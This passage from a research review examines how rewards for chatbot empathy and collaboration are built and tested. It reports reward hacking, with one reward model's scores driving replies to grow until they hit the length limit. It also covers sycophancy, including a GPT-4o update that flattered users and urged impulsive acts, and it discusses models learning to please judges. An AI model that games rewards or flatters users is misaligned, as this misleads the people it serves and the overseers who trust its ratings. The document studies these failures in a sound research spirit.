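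The best-supported way to prepare raters is frame-of-reference training, which gives them a shared understanding of what each score means. A trainer reads out the definitions and anchors and describes behavior at each level. The raters then score a practice performance and compare their scores, and the trainer explains what score it should have received and why.

Psychologists at three American universities gave 302 students this training in sessions of about 45 minutes. Another 169 students watched a general video about assessing performance instead. All the students then rated a strong manager and a weak one, each meeting with a subordinate, on qualities such as leadership and interpersonal sensitivity. The difference between the strong and weak performances accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the trained group's scores, compared with 34 percent in the untrained group's. The two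 groups rated the strong manager similarly, so nearly all the benefit came from the weak manager, whom untrained students rated too generously. Only the trained students had practised on a video, so practice alone might explain some of the difference.

If this pattern holds for empathy, training should help raters spot dismissive replies, which Kumar's crowdworkers often missed. It may help less when raters choose between two competent replies from a recent chatbot, the more common task when developers collect comparisons.

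In a meta-analysis, *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) found that frame-of-reference training works but improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. It most improves how well raters recognise what someone did and their "differential accuracy", which is roughly whether they rank people correctly on each quality. This is encouraging for a reward built on comparisons, which needs correct ranking most. But Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing, and found no significant effect. Up to an hour of training did not bring Kumar's crowdworkers close to the experts either.

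"Accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to target scores that experts have agreed on. For interpersonal sensitivity, those targets are themselves ratings. Suppose a trainer teaches all the raters that the best replies guess at an unspoken feeling, but many recipients find such guesses intrusive. The raters will agree more closely and the statistics will improve, but the training will have replaced independent errors with a shared bias, which averaging their ratings does not remove.

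### What a checklist can miss

Medical schools have argued for decades about whether examiners should tick off specific acts or give an overall, "global" rating. Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgical residents on simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, and another gave only a global rating. Residents' standing was more consistent across stations on global ratings given alone (reliability 0.85) than on checklists (0.79). Checklist scores explained 58 percent of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71 percent, so the surgeons were evidently seeing signs of expertise that the checklist left out.

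These were operations on models, but there are reasons to expect the same problem in conversation. For *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed medical students, residents and family physicians interviewing simulated patients. They started from the premise that experts interview differently from novices and that clinical examinations were not designed to account for this. An experienced doctor may learn from one well-chosen question what a student learns from five, and a checklist that gives a point for each question will favour the student.

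Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. A 2015 review by Ilgen and colleagues covered 45 studies that used both methods in medical simulations. Reliability between raters was about the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, though global ratings were again more consistent across stations (0.80 against 0.69). In an examination for internal medicine residents, only one of 27 stations had global ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Most of the studies in the review concerned surgery and other technical procedures, and the correct steps for these are easier to list than the steps for comforting someone.

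In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, a commentary on that review, Sherbino says that standardised criteria improve reliability but can direct attention to superficial features, while experts' overall judgments leave room for bias. This trade-off is more difficult for social skills because raters agree most about visible acts. A developer who drops every rubric item with low agreement will keep "asks a question" and lose "asks the right question for this person".

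An invented example shows when the narrower rubric is worth having. Suppose that half of the variation in empathy between replies comes from visible acts and the other half from how well those acts suit the recipient, and that the two halves are unrelated. A narrow rubric measures only the visible acts, with a single-rater reliability of 0.80 and no bias. An overall rating takes in both halves, but with a reliability of 0.35. The correlation between the narrow rubric and the whole skill is

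$$\sqrt{0.5 \times \text{reliability}}$$

The table compares this with the overall rating, first assuming that raters share no bias, and then assuming they share as much bias as in the earlier example about strangers' ratings.

| Raters averaged | Narrow rubric | Overall rating, no shared bias | Overall rating, with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
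| Unlimited | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With one rater, the narrow rubric does better than the overall rating in both cases. Adding raters hardly improves the rubric, because averaging can't restore the half it leaves out. The overall rating improves much more, and with five raters it is well ahead if they share no bias. If they do share bias, the overall rating needs about a dozen raters to overtake the rubric, and its advantage is never large.

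So a narrow rubric can work better when ratings are few or raters share a strong bias. Using it to train a model is riskier than using it only to measure social skill. A reward based only on visible acts doesn't reinforce suiting them to the person, and the model may stop doing so if that makes the acts easier to produce.

### Choosing the better of two performances

Comparative judgment uses almost no written criteria. Judges decide which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, and Alastair Pollitt later developed it for school examinations. Kimbell (2021) defends it in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, drawing on Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, according to which experts convey their standards better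 through examples than through rules.

Comparative judgment uses the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. In comparative judgment, the model estimates a separate score for each performance from the comparisons that included it. A reward model instead learns to predict the score from the text, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

Kimbell describes a trial in which 28 judges, most of them teachers, compared 357 portfolios of design work by secondary-school pupils. They made 3,416 comparisons, fewer than 6 percent of the possible pairs. The reported reliability was 0.95. This statistic, called scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the variation in the final scores is real:

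$$\text{SSR} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared uncertainty of a score}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

In the trial, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times their typical uncertainty, which gives a reliability of 0.95 (1 − 1/4.45²). Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays assessed by 23 judges in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*.

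These figures are so high partly because each portfolio was compared about 19 times. If 19 ordinary markers had each graded every portfolio with a reliability of only 0.5, their average grade would also have a reliability of 0.95, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Comparisons may still be more efficient, because judges in the trial found them much faster than marking, but a fair test would give both methods the same amount of judging time.

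The other reason is a flaw in the reliability statistic. Both studies used adaptive pairing, in which software picks pairs that earlier results suggest are close in quality. Comparing close pairs is more informative, so raters need to make fewer comparisons. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

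For example, judges might toss a coin to choose between four equally good replies, A, B, C and D. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. The software then pairs the winners with each other and the losers with each other, and A beats C while B beats D. A now has two wins and D has none. Because they look far apart, the software avoids pairing them, so A can't lose to D. Random pairing would sometimes match them, and the false gap would tend to shrink.

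A better check is to have two separate panels judge the same work and compare their rankings. Kimbell reports that the panels' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87 for mathematics. For essays on the theory of knowledge, they correlated at only 0.64, even though the reported reliability was 0.95. Judging empathy is probably more like judging the essays than judging the mathematics.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes an experiment in which Bramley and Vitello gave the same 150 English essays to two sets of examiners, one comparing adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after the researchers estimated the inflation by having judges compare every essay in a subset with every other. Random pairing gave 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures, so the apparently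 less reliable scale was no less valid.

The software's developers have since proposed a fix that Bramley accepts. It keeps paired items at least 1.5 logits apart, so the favourite wins about 82 percent of the time, and it requires at least 15 rounds of judging before anyone trusts the statistic. Bramley still asks whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only slower. The extra judging can be expensive, though. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends about 41 comparisons per item, or 20,500 for 1,000 replies.

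Comparative judgment would suit the reply "Oh no. After *you* trained him?", because a judge can prefer it without finding a criterion it meets. But the method doesn't reveal why judges preferred it, and if most of them are swayed by length or a confident tone, the scale will reflect that bias. A comparison also can't show that both replies are bad. If both encourage the woman to resign by email tonight, one still wins, so a developer needs written criteria for such dangers even when comparisons decide everything else.

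The choice of judges matters at least as much without a rubric as with one, because the judges' private standards replace the written ones. Whitehouse and Pollitt found evidence that judges of school essays need to be teaching at the level they are judging. It is less clear who has the equivalent experience to judge a reply to someone passed over for promotion. Counsellors and people who have been passed over themselves are both plausible judges, and having each group rank the same replies would show how much the choice of judges changes the reward.

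## How have rewards for empathy and collaboration been built, and what did they achieve?

Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more empathetic or better at working with people, and most report large gains. In nearly every case, an AI system rather than a person supplied the scores during training. An AI system often scored the finished chatbot too, so the gains are better evidence of real improvement when the final evaluator differs from the one used in training.

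Many of these projects use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, each reply gets a reward *r*, and training makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Suppose four replies to the woman who lost the promotion get rewards of 0.70, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.78. GRPO gives the best reply an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41. Rewards of 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 would produce the same advantages. GRPO therefore magnifies small differences, and if these come from noise or a judge's bias toward longer replies, training reinforces them as strongly as real differences in skill. PPO, an older algorithm, instead compares each reward with a prediction from a second network.

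### Learned preferences

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a companion chatbot that the company NatureSelect built on the open model Qwen3-32B. They did not want annotators to decide which replies were empathetic, because a reply that seems intrusive to a reserved person may feel natural to an expressive one, and they expected annotators to drift towards replies they personally preferred. They also distrusted what users say about themselves, because someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical ones when under stress.

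The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Gemini inferred from each conversation what the user was like and what they wanted, then wrote five replies, which it scored from poor to excellent. The conversation's original annotator verified the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies into a model answer, and the researchers trained reward models on pairs that each contained a model answer and a weaker reply.

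The stereotyped ratings in the EMPA pilot suggest that the worry about annotators is reasonable. But the annotators' check is the only step in this procedure that tests Gemini's guess against what the user wanted. If Gemini tends to misread reserved people, its mistakes will consistently bias the training data.

The researchers compared two kinds of reward model. One, based on WorldPM, gives each reply a single score. The other, a generative judge, first writes out what the user seems to need and then assesses whether the reply provides it. On new pairs from the same source, WorldPM chose the better reply 98 percent of the time and the generative judge 93 percent, but the judge's test was stricter because it had to choose correctly whichever reply came first.

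WorldPM nevertheless failed as a reward. The chatbot's replies soon grew longer, because longer replies scored higher, until they reached the length limit. The better replies in the training pairs had usually been longer, so WorldPM had learned to score longer replies higher. When the generative judge supplied the reward, scores rose steadily, without the spike seen with WorldPM.

Two changes made WorldPM harder to exploit. The first rewarded a reply for its estimated chance of beating a fixed reference answer, which delayed the exploitation from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second made the reward binary, giving a reply 1 if it was more likely than not to beat the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose WorldPM gives a reply a 60 percent chance of beating the reference, and a padded version of it 90 percent. Padding adds 0.3 to a reward equal to the probability but nothing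 to a binary reward, since both versions earn 1. Padding still raises the binary reward when it moves a weak reply above 50 percent, which may be why binary rewards only delayed the problem.

The researchers' second reward was for sounding human. As in Raychev's story-writing experiment, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to which judge would work in training. A judge given only the reply identified 91 percent of a set of especially deceptive machine-written lines, while a judge also given the conversation identified 31 percent. But training on the first judge produced natural-sounding replies that ignored what the user had said, so the researchers used the second.

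The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for the original Qwen3-32B and four for Doubao 1.5 Character, a larger commercial model. Gemini scored this test and had also written the reference answers and much of the reward models' training data. A panel of four AI models, again including Gemini, gave the chatbot 75 points and the original 52. Despite its training on an empathy reward, the chatbot did poorly at accepting and sharing users' feelings in the simulated conversations, though it was fairly good at helping them see their situation differently.

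*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler learned reward for replies to long posts on Chinese counselling sites. The reward model turns the post and the reply into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It learned to place a counsellor's answer closer to the post than answers with a mismatched emotion, stock phrases, or answers to other posts. A reply earns 1 if the similarity passes a threshold, plus a separate reward for following a set format. The researchers used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the total.

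Human evaluators chose the resulting model's answers as the best 44.3 percent of the time, more often than those of strong alternatives. The reward is still crude. Its bad examples train it to detect whether an answer is specific to the post, but they give it little basis for choosing between the listening reply and the planning reply, since both respond to the woman's news.

### Rubric judges

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, used a written rubric. They took 671 anonymised profiles from an online personality forum, had GPT-4o invent conversations for these people, and trained small models to reply. Before each reply, the model has to summarise the user's situation, reason about it and name the user's emotion. The reward has three equal parts:

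- **Format:** whether the output contains all the required sections.
- **Emotion:** 1 if the named emotion matches the label in the data, and 0 if not.
- **Rubric:** an AI judge's combined score for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the persona, and safety.

Only the last part, the judge's score, measures the quality of the reply. The other two don't affect GRPO's updates when every reply in a group has the right format and names the same emotion, so the judge's score probably determines most updates late in training.

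Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model to imitate the easier invented conversations. Testing the models at each stage showed where the improvement came from. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-mini scoring everything except emotion accuracy on a five-point scale:

| | Original model | After imitation | After imitation and rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
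| Names the right emotion | 9.5% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| Empathy | 2.59 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Relevance | 3.22 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Consistency with persona | 3.75 | 4.39 | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.49 | 4.54 | 4.66 |

Nearly all the gain in empathy came from imitation. Across the four models that Yuan and colleagues trained, the rubric reward added only 0.02 to 0.08 points to the empathy score, and relevance and safety fell slightly on the smallest model. The rubric reward still did better than a conventional reward model trained on preferences, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's empathy score from 3.74 to 3.10.

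Three psychology experts also compared replies in 160 test cases and generally preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a specialised counselling model. This is better evidence than GPT-5-mini's scores, because those were based on the same five criteria as the reward. But the experts were comparing whole systems, so their preference may reflect what Kardia-R1 learned by imitation rather than from the reward.

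Most rubrics describe what the supporter does. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that empathy also depends on how the other person receives it. Their reward scores three things: how well the supporter's reply takes in the seeker's feelings and expresses that understanding, how the reply would come across emotionally to the seeker, and how the whole exchange looks to a bystander. The planning reply might score well with a bystander who finds the advice sensible, but badly on the seeker's side if the woman would feel brushed off.

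This is a sensible response to the gap between recipients' and outsiders' ratings, but the seeker's score is still an estimate because the people who wrote the messages in the training data never saw the new replies. *PERM* reports improvements of more than 10 percent over earlier methods on a test of emotional intelligence and on everyday conversations. In a blinded user study, 70 percent preferred its replies.

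#### A rubric that changes during the conversation

A fixed rubric gives comfort and advice the same weight from the first message to the last. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, propose a system called CARE, which writes a new rubric for every turn. The rubric always has three dimensions: cognitive empathy (understanding the person's view of the situation), affective empathy (recognising and validating feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the person move forward). Their weights *w* add up to 1, and each has its own criteria:

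$$\text{reward} = \sum_{d} w_d \times (\text{average score on the criteria for dimension } d)$$

In an invented example, the listening reply scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 on the three dimensions, and the planning reply 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. When the woman first shares her news, the rubric might use weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If she later asks what to say to her manager, the weights might become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

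| | Reward when she shares the news | Reward when she asks what to say |
|---|---|---|
| Listening reply | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Planning reply | 0.44 | 0.64 |

A model called the rubric generator chooses the weights and writes the criteria. It first learned from 1,500 AI-written rubrics. The researchers then collected 2,800 pairs of replies to people seeking emotional support and had three annotators judge each pair. The generator earned a reward when an AI judge using its rubric gave a higher score to the reply most annotators preferred. It also earned a reward for giving the most weight to the kind of support that this reply mainly offered.

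When the conversation doesn't show what the person needs, however, the generator can only fall back on what most annotators would choose.

Huang and colleagues put this reward into two existing training systems, one of which, RLVER, is discussed below. They tested the trained models with judges from three companies, and the gain on EMPA varied with the judge. The better of the two trained models scored 96 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, up from 15 before training. It scored 84 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 16, and 38 with GPT-5.5, up from 23.

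Scores rose with all three judges, but by 80 points with one and 15 with another. The largest gain came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a smaller model from the same family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had scored the replies during training. The rubric's three dimensions also come from EMPA, so the test measured much the same things as the reward. On EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis, the gains were between 6 and 16 points.

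### A simulated person's feelings

Another approach has an AI system play the recipient and report how the conversation makes that character feel. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one such system, SAGE, at Tencent and described it in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Each character has a personality, a detailed account of what went wrong, and an intention it must not reveal, such as wanting to hear that it was not at fault or wanting advice that will help.

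The character has an emotion score from 0 to 100. After every reply from the chatbot, the language model playing the character works through five steps:

1. What is the reply trying to express?
2. Does it fit the character's purpose and hidden intention?
3. What goes through the character's mind?
4. How does the character feel about the reply?
5. By how much does the emotion score change, from −10 to +10?

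In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned this test into a reward by dividing the final emotion score by 100. Suppose SAGE plays the woman who lost the promotion, her hidden intention is to have someone listen, and her score starts at 50. The listening reply raises it by 7. The chatbot then moves on to a plan, which lowers it by 5, and asks about her colleague, which raises it by 8. If the conversation ends there, the reward is 0.60. The same replies could have earned a very different reward if her hidden intention had been to get advice.

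RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". In mathematics, a verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by comparing an answer with the correct one. Wang and colleagues use the word because the emotion score comes from a fixed series of reasoning steps about a defined character, and each change comes with a written explanation. A developer can check that explanation against the character's hidden intention, which isn't possible for a stranger in a transcript. This traceability is useful, but the size of each change is still a language model's estimate, which nothing outside the simulation can confirm.

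Training with PPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on SAGE's test of 100 new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2 when the model also had to write down its thoughts before replying. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. With GRPO and written thoughts, the average reached 72.0. Without written thoughts, the average reached 61.7 with PPO and 68.3 with GRPO, and these models tended towards stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". Scores in mathematics and in following instructions barely changed.

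The simulated people were fairly easy to please. Wang and colleagues say they might respond well to general encouragement even when a reply missed what they wanted. Half of the 500 training scenarios featured someone who wanted analysis, guidance or advice, but training mainly increased praise and expressions of deep empathy, and advice stayed rare. In the best model, though, the effect of advice on the simulated person's mood went from strongly negative to positive.

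The researchers also tried stricter characters, who responded well to 33 percent of the support strategies offered to them instead of 52 percent. Training with them produced a worse model, even when the test also used strict characters (44.7 against 59.6). A likely reason, the researchers suggest, is that a weak model seldom gets positive feedback from a strict character and so has little to learn from. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the characters that are easiest to learn from also reward misplaced warmth.

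#### Do the simulated feelings resemble real ones?

SAGE's emotion scores correlate at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to study the relationship between counsellors and clients. DeepSeek-V3, the model that played the characters, also filled in the questionnaire for them after reading their simulated thoughts. The high correlation therefore shows that the model is consistent with itself, but it doesn't validate the scores against ratings from human clients.

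In a second check, Zhang, Ma and colleagues showed four annotators 100 points in conversations and asked whether the character's emotion score should rise or fall. The annotators agreed with SAGE 85.3 percent of the time and with each other 78.5 percent of the time. SAGE therefore predicts the guesses of people outside a conversation well, at least about the direction of a change, but those people and SAGE could share the same mistakes about how support feels.

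DeepSeek-V3 simulated the characters in both RLVER's training and its main test. The jump from 13.3 to 79.2 shows that the model learned to satisfy these characters in new scenarios, but it could have done so partly by learning what kind of talk DeepSeek-V3 treats as comforting.

### Rewards from how a conversation turns out

Collaboration has a goal, so a reward can depend on whether the participants reached it. It is hard to tell which remarks deserve the credit, because a conversation may succeed despite a clumsy remark or fail after a good question that the other person ignored.

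*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Sotopia, a simulated setting where AI characters with private goals negotiate, persuade each other or work together. After a conversation ends, an AI model reads all of it and estimates how much each line contributed to the speaker's goal, to the relationship and to gaining useful knowledge. A reward model learns to predict these estimates from the conversation so far, and its scores are then used to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Including the relationship matters because a character could otherwise win a negotiation by bullying the other side. An AI judge gave the trained model 8.31 out of 10 for achieving its goals across Sotopia's scenarios and 7.17 on the hardest ones.

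In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) use a simulated user to continue the conversation several times after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of these conversations. A conversation scores well if the finished work meets the user's goal and an AI judge finds the assistant engaging, and it loses points for length.

Suppose the woman asks for help with an email to her manager. The assistant could write a draft, or first ask whether she wants feedback on her application or a review of the decision. A rater who sees only that turn might give the draft 0.7 and the question 0.4, so the usual method of rating one reply at a time would train the assistant not to ask. But if three simulated conversations that continue from the draft score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at the end, and three that continue from the question score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average reward is 0.5 for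 the draft and 0.8 for the question.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and tested it on writing, coding and mathematics with simulated users. On average, it performed the tasks 18.5 percent better than the comparison models, and AI judges rated it 46.3 percent higher for interactivity. Then 201 people each wrote a document with either the trained assistant or one of two untrained versions. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4 percent less time. Participants were rating help they had received themselves, and all three assistants used the same underlying model, so the difference can reasonably be attributed to the training. The study with people tested only a narrow form of collaboration, in which one person and an assistant produce a text.

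### Who checked the gains?

| System | Source of the reward | Main evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | Simulated continuations | 201 people who used the assistant, plus AI judges |
| PERM | Scores from the supporter's, seeker's and bystander's sides | Blinded user study, plus benchmarks |
| Kardia-R1 | Five-part rubric, format and emotion label | Three psychology experts, plus an AI judge using the same five criteria |
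| Empathy-R1 | Similarity between post and reply | Human evaluators, plus automatic measures |
| CARE | Rubric that changes each turn | Three AI judges, one from the same family as the training judge |
| Echo-N1 | Generative judge and reference answers | AI judges, including the model that wrote the reference answers |
| RLVER | Simulated person's emotion score | The same simulated people, in new scenarios |
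| Sotopia-RL | Credit for each line of a finished conversation | AI judge |

CollabLLM is the only system whose main evidence clearly comes from the people it helped, and they wanted help with a document, not comfort. PERM's user study comes closest for empathy, although preferring a reply is a weaker result than feeling better because of it. Outside raters judged Kardia-R1 and Empathy-R1. The main results for the other four systems come from AI judges, and RLVER was tested with the same judge used to train it.

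Huang and colleagues compared three of the earlier methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, using SAGE's scenarios, EQBench3 and EMPA. Each table cell gives the score from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then the score from GPT-5.5.

| | SAGE's scenarios | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.1 / 31.9 | 42.5 / 32.1 | 15.4 / 23.0 |
| PERM | 9.6 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 17.3 |
| Kardia-R1 | 25.5 / 63.5 | 28.8 / 24.2 | 11.4 / 11.8 |
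| RLVER | 46.5 / 65.0 | 44.2 / 32.0 | 26.1 / 19.2 |

RLVER improved greatly on the kind of scenario it had trained on. It scored almost the same as the untrained model on EQBench3, and on EMPA one judge found an improvement while the other did not. Kardia-R1 did worse than the untrained model on both EQBench3 and EMPA, according to both judges. PERM improved on EQBench3 but little or not at all on the other tests.

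Huang and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and may not have used each one under the conditions that suit it. Kardia-R1, for instance, was trained to reply using a user profile. Even so, a model that had become more empathetic in general should have improved at least a little on most of these tests, and none of the three did so consistently.

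## Do models learn to please raters instead of acquiring the skill?

PERM, Kardia-R1 and RLVER all improved on some tests and not on others, as we would expect if training had taught them a particular judge's preferences. But uneven scores can have other causes, such as an unfamiliar prompt format. Better evidence comes from studies that measure something besides the rating, such as whether a user is willing to make up after a quarrel, or whether an answer is true. They show that people often rate replies highly for reasons that have little to do with skill, and that chatbots have many of the habits that earn these high ratings, though the evidence that the ratings caused those habits is weaker.

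### What would count as each

A heuristic is a habit that raises ratings whether or not it suits the recipient, while a skilled model adapts its reply to what the recipient needs. Suppose three women each tell a chatbot they lost a promotion. One wants company, another wants a plan, and the third has written a furious resignation email that she means to send tonight. A model with only a habit might tell all three, "That must hurt. You deserve so much better." The woman who wants company may be glad to hear it, so her rating can't show whether the model has the skill. The woman with the email may be just as pleased, even though it is a bad reply for her.

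A model could also please raters by working out what its grader rewards and doing that, rather than by following a fixed habit. It would look skilled as long as the grader rewarded skill.

### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

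OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives 0.8 to a reply that asks the woman to wait before resigning and 0.5 to one that cheers her on, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the reward, the cautious reply scores 0.70 and the cheering reply 0.60. Raising the thumbs signal's share to half reverses those scores.

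OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. The testers had noticed something they couldn't fully specify, much as Polanyi would have predicted. The episode also shows that asking recipients for ratings doesn't prevent flattery, because the people clicking thumbs-up were the ones receiving the replies. But OpenAI diagnosed the problem after the fact. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company reports no comparison with and without the thumbs signal.

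Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people. They first checked how common it is in 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of cases.

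Strangers on a forum may be a harsh standard. Meng (2026) questioned the study's methods and interpretation in a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They also note that they got similar results using crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline.

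The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

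| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

In the live chat, endorsement raised the quality rating by about as much as it lowered people's willingness to make amends. A developer who used the quality rating as a reward would train the model towards the more damaging reply. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

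People don't seem to notice this kind of flattery. Stanford (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship beyond money.

In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral. Whether the reply endorsed people's conduct affected their belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends, but its tone had no significant effect on either. A rater in a hurry may reward both "That must hurt" and "You were right to shout at him" as supportive, though only the second endorses what the person did.

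The experiments measured only what people intended to do, not whether they did it. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism. In the live chats, the researchers had only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have deserved the endorsement.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested only how replies affect people, although Meng's letter credits the study with linking the way developers align models to the way people behave. The researchers suggest that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model to find out.

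Users' ratings can also fail to reflect the quality of a collaboration. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a chatbot on three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Some read beforehand that their model was more or less capable than it was. Participants' opinions of the model changed during the session depending on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. The quality of the finished work made no significant difference.

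A rater's expectations should matter less when comparing two replies from the same assistant, since those expectations affect both ratings. The rater's confidence is more worrying, because one reply can make a person feel more capable than the other does without improving the work.

### Warmth

Someone can also go along with a false belief because correcting it would feel unkind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied whether training models to be warm makes them do this. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

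The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the Earth is flat. People in distress are most likely to bring out a chatbot's warmth, and they received the least accurate answers.

Warmth itself seems to have made the models less accurate. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. They had evidently kept most of their general knowledge but were worse at giving correct answers in open conversation.

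This experiment used imitation and no reward, so it doesn't show that raters taught the models to put harmony before truth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and inaccuracy may come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who favour warmth over correctness. The experiment doesn't rule out raters as the source, because it started with finished chatbots, whose earlier training on people's preferences could have created the link.

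In either case, rewarding warmth may also increase agreement with false beliefs, even if no rater ever prefers a false answer. A good nurse can be kind and still tell a patient something unwelcome. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

### Formula

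A reply can be kind and accurate and still follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) listed ten "tactics" identifiable in a text, including paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. They compared how three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts. Outside raters found the models' replies more empathic, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the people's replies.

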